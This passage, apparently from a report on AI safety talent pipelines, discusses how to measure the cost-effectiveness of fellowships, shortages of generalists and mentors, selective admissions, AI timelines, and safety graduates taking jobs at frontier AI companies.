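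The evaluators agreed that the costs weren't directly comparable. One of the camp's organizers also saw the programs as complementary, but rejected the idea of stages, because people arrive at the camp with all levels of experience and someone who led a project one year may join someone else's the next. If careers are that irregular, a funder can't easily tell which stage is the bottleneck.

### The Center for AI Safety's model

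The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, made a more formal attempt in 2023. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is one year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must also be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, the ability of AI models to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) calculates how much research a program adds for its cost. For each of 60 years, the model multiplies together a participant's research time, relevance, productivity, chance of staying in AI and a discount for later work. It adds up the yearly results, then multiplies the sum by the participant's ability and a weight for the type of researcher. It subtracts the same total without the program and divides the difference by cost. In a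 simplified example with no discounting, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a scientist for 58 years. That makes 11.6 expected research years, or 58 per $1 million if the program costs $200,000.

| Program | Cost | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---:|---:|
| Social at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 390 |
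| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 340 |
| Group at a top university | $350,000 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 4.7 |
| *Comparison: one very able scientist for a year* | $500,000 | 170 |

Among the programs for professionals, the social scored 74 times as high as the prize. The social cost about $15 per participant and the prize $300, which alone produced a roughly 19-fold gap. The model also counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist. Because the social drew many professors and the prize many engineers, this weighting widened the gap to more than 100-fold. Later adjustments narrowed it to 74-fold.

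The estimate of 150 research years for the social comes from assuming that a cheap event very slightly changed what many senior people worked on for years afterwards. The result also doesn't scale, so spending $1 million on conference socials could not produce 29,000 research years.

Student programs scored lower largely because the model discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so six years of research done eight years from now count about as much as one year done today. The Center reasoned that early work in a young field has more influence on its growth, but acknowledged that others might prefer later research on more advanced systems.

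Judgments about relevance matter even more, because a program's result can differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which research is useful. The Center called its inputs first-pass guesses, and several of the programs it rated were its own.

The last row of the table is relevant to the multiplier argument. By the Center's own numbers, undergraduate stipends were about twice as cost-effective as paying a very able scientist directly, a university group was slightly worse, and the other two student programs were far worse. But the unit measures only research, so policy staff and the generalists Kairos now wants to train would add almost nothing to a program's score.

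## Disputes over whom the pipeline produces

Some field-builders now think AI safety has a greater shortage of generalists, who run projects, programs and organizations, than of researchers. Other critics say the pipeline trains more beginners than the field can supervise, turns away good people, prepares trainees for work that AI will soon do, or supplies staff to the companies building the systems they worry about.

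### Researchers and generalists

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation argued in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* that the hardest roles to fill were founders, program managers, grantmakers, communications staff and chiefs of staff. They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000–2,500 people that year, and roughly seven fellowships for other work, with around 300 people. They estimated that only 5–10 field-building generalists a year were hired out of existing programs.

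The fellowship numbers alone don't prove a shortage. Kairos and Constellation also say that a few thousand people work as researchers and a few hundred in other roles, so training is about as lopsided as employment. Their evidence from hiring is stronger, though it comes from their own hiring and from anecdotes rather than a systematic count. Research openings often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other openings often attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five qualified applicants.

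The shortage of qualified candidates also depends on what "qualified" means. Kairos and Constellation require general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful knowledge of AI safety. They accept that outsiders can do finance, legal or HR work, but think program managers need to know the field well enough to spot opportunities outsiders would miss. Some employers have had less trouble finding candidates. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven organization leaders and recruiters. One interviewee on the hiring side routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance. Another organization hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who learned enough about the field within weeks. If such cases are common, part of the shortage comes from the way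 employers screen.

The complaint predates Kairos's involvement. In 2025, a young applicant who had spent six months failing to get into fellowships argued that the pipeline was too geared toward researchers. Fellowships are where people learn about the field and show commitment to it, but most select for research skill. Employers then treat a research fellowship as a sign of commitment even when filling management jobs, so former researchers end up in jobs that use their second-best skills. One experienced hirer replied that a former researcher would still be the better choice to manage a technical team, because teaching a researcher to manage is easier than teaching a manager enough of the technical side to set priorities. That seems right for research teams, but it is a weaker reason to prefer researchers for events or communications jobs.

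Kairos and Constellation responded to the shortage with the Generator Residency, a three-month program in Berkeley that pays $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents pitch projects and get a budget and an experienced mentor to carry them out. The first cohort, in summer 2026, had 27 people. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes projects such as a workshop for mid-career professionals considering AI safety, training for new managers, an eight-day policy program in Washington for technical people, and a weekend to introduce 40 top debaters to the field. A few residents worked as chiefs of staff. Most of the projects recruit, train or place other people, so much of the residency's value depends on how well those efforts turn out.

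The organizers hope to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months of the program's end, or by late August 2027. They have not yet published placement figures.

Kairos and Constellation had an interest in the diagnosis because they were launching a program to address it, and Kairos later received its $50 million grant partly to expand such work. But there is also some support from MATS, which mainly trains researchers. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and reported growing demand for people who manage projects across organizations and turn technical work into action. In 2026 MATS added a track for founders and field-builders. In London, early-career generalists started Gen Stream, partly because the Generator Residency is in the US and runs only once a year. Gen Stream is still small, and a cohort may not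 run if too few suitable people apply.

### Juniors and mentors

Research organizations are short of people with enough experience to supervise others. Teichman found that even organizations with money to hire could take on only a few juniors per senior researcher before the quality of supervision fell. They therefore look for people who need little supervision, and avoid risky hires because a mistake would use up time they can't spare. This is why organizations can complain that they can't find staff even when their field has thousands of trainees. Some larger organizations, by contrast, had room for more people but couldn't get approval for the positions.

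BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found much the same in research, policy and communications. The hiring managers struggled most to find people who cared deeply about AI risk and could lead work on their own.

An employer's best evidence that someone can work independently is having worked with them, or a recommendation from a colleague the employer trusts. Fellowships provide both, so employers can use them as long job trials. But according to Teichman's interviewees, three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They wanted longer evaluations, though some also suggested four-week trials purely for hiring, which would produce less research but let employers screen four or five times as many people. Teichman's report also proposed that mentors fill out a standard evaluation of each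 fellow, because nearly everyone gets praise in ordinary academic references.

Training fewer beginners would ease the pressure on mentors now but leave fewer people to become mentors later. Whether that matters depends on how much time is left before transformative AI. A quicker remedy is to hire research managers, who take over part of the supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that they don't need to be great researchers, although good ones are hard to find too. Kairos plans to hire some for SPAR, its research training program, to support less experienced mentors.

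The shortage of mentors is partly due to how selective programs are. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for winter 2026. Some of the people it turned away may have been able to supervise beginners adequately, or MATS may have been right that they would have done it badly. A comparison of fellows' results under stronger and weaker mentors would help settle how far programs could lower their standards for mentors, but nobody has published one.

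### Who gets turned away

Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% if you count only people who completed every stage of the application. SPAR is less selective, with a rate of about 8% if it takes 500 of the 6,000 people who applied to its latest round.

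Low acceptance rates can exaggerate how many people the field loses, because the same person may apply to several programs and be counted by each. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of getting into at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because the strongest applicants get several offers and others get none. AI tools have also made applications easier to write, and many of the additional applications in SPAR's recent surge were weak.

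Unfilled places are more worrying. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance, and reviewers of thousands of applications have little time for each, so programs that leave places empty are probably rejecting some people who would have done well. Places may also be empty because few applicants meet the basic requirements, which is the paper's tentative explanation for governance programs. Without following up rejected applicants, programs can't tell how often each explanation is right.

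Experienced professionals also have difficulty entering the field. Those interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* averaged 15 years of experience, and 13 called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Several said employers would rather leave a job open than risk the wrong hire. A public health worker commented that people in AI safety had dismissed former government employees as too rigid and rule-bound.

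These accounts probably overrepresent frustrated applicants, since most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the subject. Employers also have reasons to be cautious. One received 670 applications for a single special projects job. Another found that candidates with impressive operations resumes did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. A recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their resumes. But leaving a job unfilled also has a downside, which should matter more to employers who think transformative AI is only a few years away.

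Location narrows the field further. In-person work tests that last several days are hard for people who need visas or can't leave their jobs. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* complained that most opportunities are in the US and Europe, especially the UK, and that the few open to applicants worldwide are for technical people. There is interest elsewhere. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026) reports that a three-month program in Cape Town accepted about 1% of applicants. It had ten fellows, which implies roughly 1,000 applicants.

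Adding places is the most direct response, and MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Other proposals would make rejected applications more useful. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, provides template letters that direct people to other ways of gaining skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests letting someone who narrowly misses one program skip the first application stage at another. Kairos's shared applicant database could make that easier, although it could also spread one program's misjudgment of an applicant to all the others.

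### Trainees and AI progress

A beginner who gets a place and a good mentor may still run out of time. One reader told Asya Bergal that half of newcomers might never catch up with AI at research, and expected AI to surpass top human experts in about 2028. If that happens at the end of 2028, someone who starts in early 2027 would have a little over a year to contribute to research if they became useful in nine months, the slow end of Kairos's estimate for its best participants, and no time if they took two years.

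One reply was that newcomers can use the same AI models to learn faster and fill gaps in their knowledge. Another was that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risks, or from building tools that help governments and companies coordinate, so falling behind at research needn't matter much. The skeptical reader agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications, but argued that people who can't help with research are less useful to mentors and collaborators and so get fewer chances to advance. Their jobs might also soon consist of managing AI agents, work that another AI agent could do.

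Bergal thinks short timelines count somewhat against programs for high school students, but not against most capacity-building, because she has often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved. That answers the worry about slow training, but it doesn't show that people will still be needed for that work a year from now.

Teichman's interviews give the worry some support, at least for technical jobs. Experienced engineers got more from AI tools because they could recognize and correct badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced programs that someone later had to rewrite. In late 2025, employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, though the need may already be falling faster than they forecast.

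Yet these employers most wanted, at the time, people who could quickly run experiments within an established research program, the work they expected AI to take over. A fellowship that trains people for current openings could therefore leave them with the wrong skills. Most of the technical organizations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, but a short program can't easily teach people to do that.

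Kairos and Constellation cite the same prospect as a reason to train generalists, since AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. The argument is plausible for founders and for jobs that depend on personal trust, but less convincing for routine operations. Kairos itself says the surge in applications has forced it to get better at automating large parts of its operations and screening.

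### Jobs at AI companies

Some trainees go on to capabilities work, which means making AI systems more powerful. In MATS's survey of its first four programs, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was doing this, compared with about 35 who had alignment jobs or internships. Later MATS data, which a staff member cited in the discussion of Bergal's essay, showed about eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The earlier sample was too small to show whether the share working on capabilities has risen.

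MATS's defenders argue that each new researcher matters more to safety than to capabilities because safety has so few. In one hypothetical, MATS adds 500 people each to a pool of 10,000 capabilities researchers and a pool of 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers improves from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the trainees went into capabilities. The MATS staff member guessed that one new safety researcher might make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten would also be reasonable. If either guess is close, an 8:1 ratio in favor of safety is easily good enough.

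But the ratio doesn't account for the speed of AI progress. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast will count the 500 extra capabilities researchers as a harm even if the number of safety researchers grows proportionally more. The two categories also overlap. One commenter pointed out that methods for making current models more reliable can speed up AI development without solving the problem of controlling much more capable systems, yet a person doing that work would still count as a safety researcher.

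A broader criticism is that earlier capacity-building helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Another commenter on Bergal's essay said that if those companies count as results of capacity-building, it has probably done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the forum LessWrong, found this plausible but not obvious. He argued that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the benefits of the wider movement, including a long public record of taking the risks seriously.

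Habryka objects to particular kinds of capacity-building. As a rough test, he expects work to be quite harmful if it sends people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and quite good if it puts them in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

Bergal doubts that the movement sped up AI by much. She thinks that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks more blindly and with less time to prepare usefully. She also argues that AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that new programs can speed it up only a little. The second argument is more relevant to deciding what to fund now, and it doesn't depend on who was responsible for OpenAI. But it doesn't fully answer Habryka's concern, because a program that doesn't noticeably speed up AI could still give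 its graduates incentives that change what they work on or are willing to say.

One person who hires in the field complained that the typical MATS participant had become worse for AI safety over several cohorts, and that half couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS disputed this, saying that measures of participants' technical ability had consistently risen and that more of its mentors now care mainly about the ability to carry out research. Both could be partly right, because well-paid machine-learning jobs attract strong engineers whether or not they care about the risks, which may already affect who applies.

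People disagree about safety jobs at AI companies even when they agree on what the jobs involve. Bergal's essay presents the career stories of nine people as examples of high-impact work, including Neel Nanda, who is at Google DeepMind, and Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI. One commenter on the essay hoped that recent recruitment would produce few new company employees, and called that "a plus not a minus".

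The case for such jobs is that some safety work can be done only inside the companies. Teichman cites building safety measures into a commercial model without making it worse at coding or following instructions. But companies fill those jobs largely with engineers they already employ, so outside fellows are more likely to enter through research, where they are further from decisions about the product.

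That makes it harder to answer an objection raised in comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, a 2024 account of what employers wanted. One commenter argued that the fewer safety-minded people wanted to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to join. Another replied that junior staff could change almost nothing there, that their presence helped the company, and that they would do more good elsewhere. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Programs would normally count a graduate who takes a safety job at OpenAI as a successful placement, but anyone who thinks such people do more good elsewhere would count that graduate as a loss.

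The funder couldn't easily keep its trainees away from AI companies. MATS draws some of its mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's own safety fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, has workspace at Constellation, one of the capacity-building team's biggest grantees. Programs already have too few experienced researchers, and cutting those ties would leave them with fewer.
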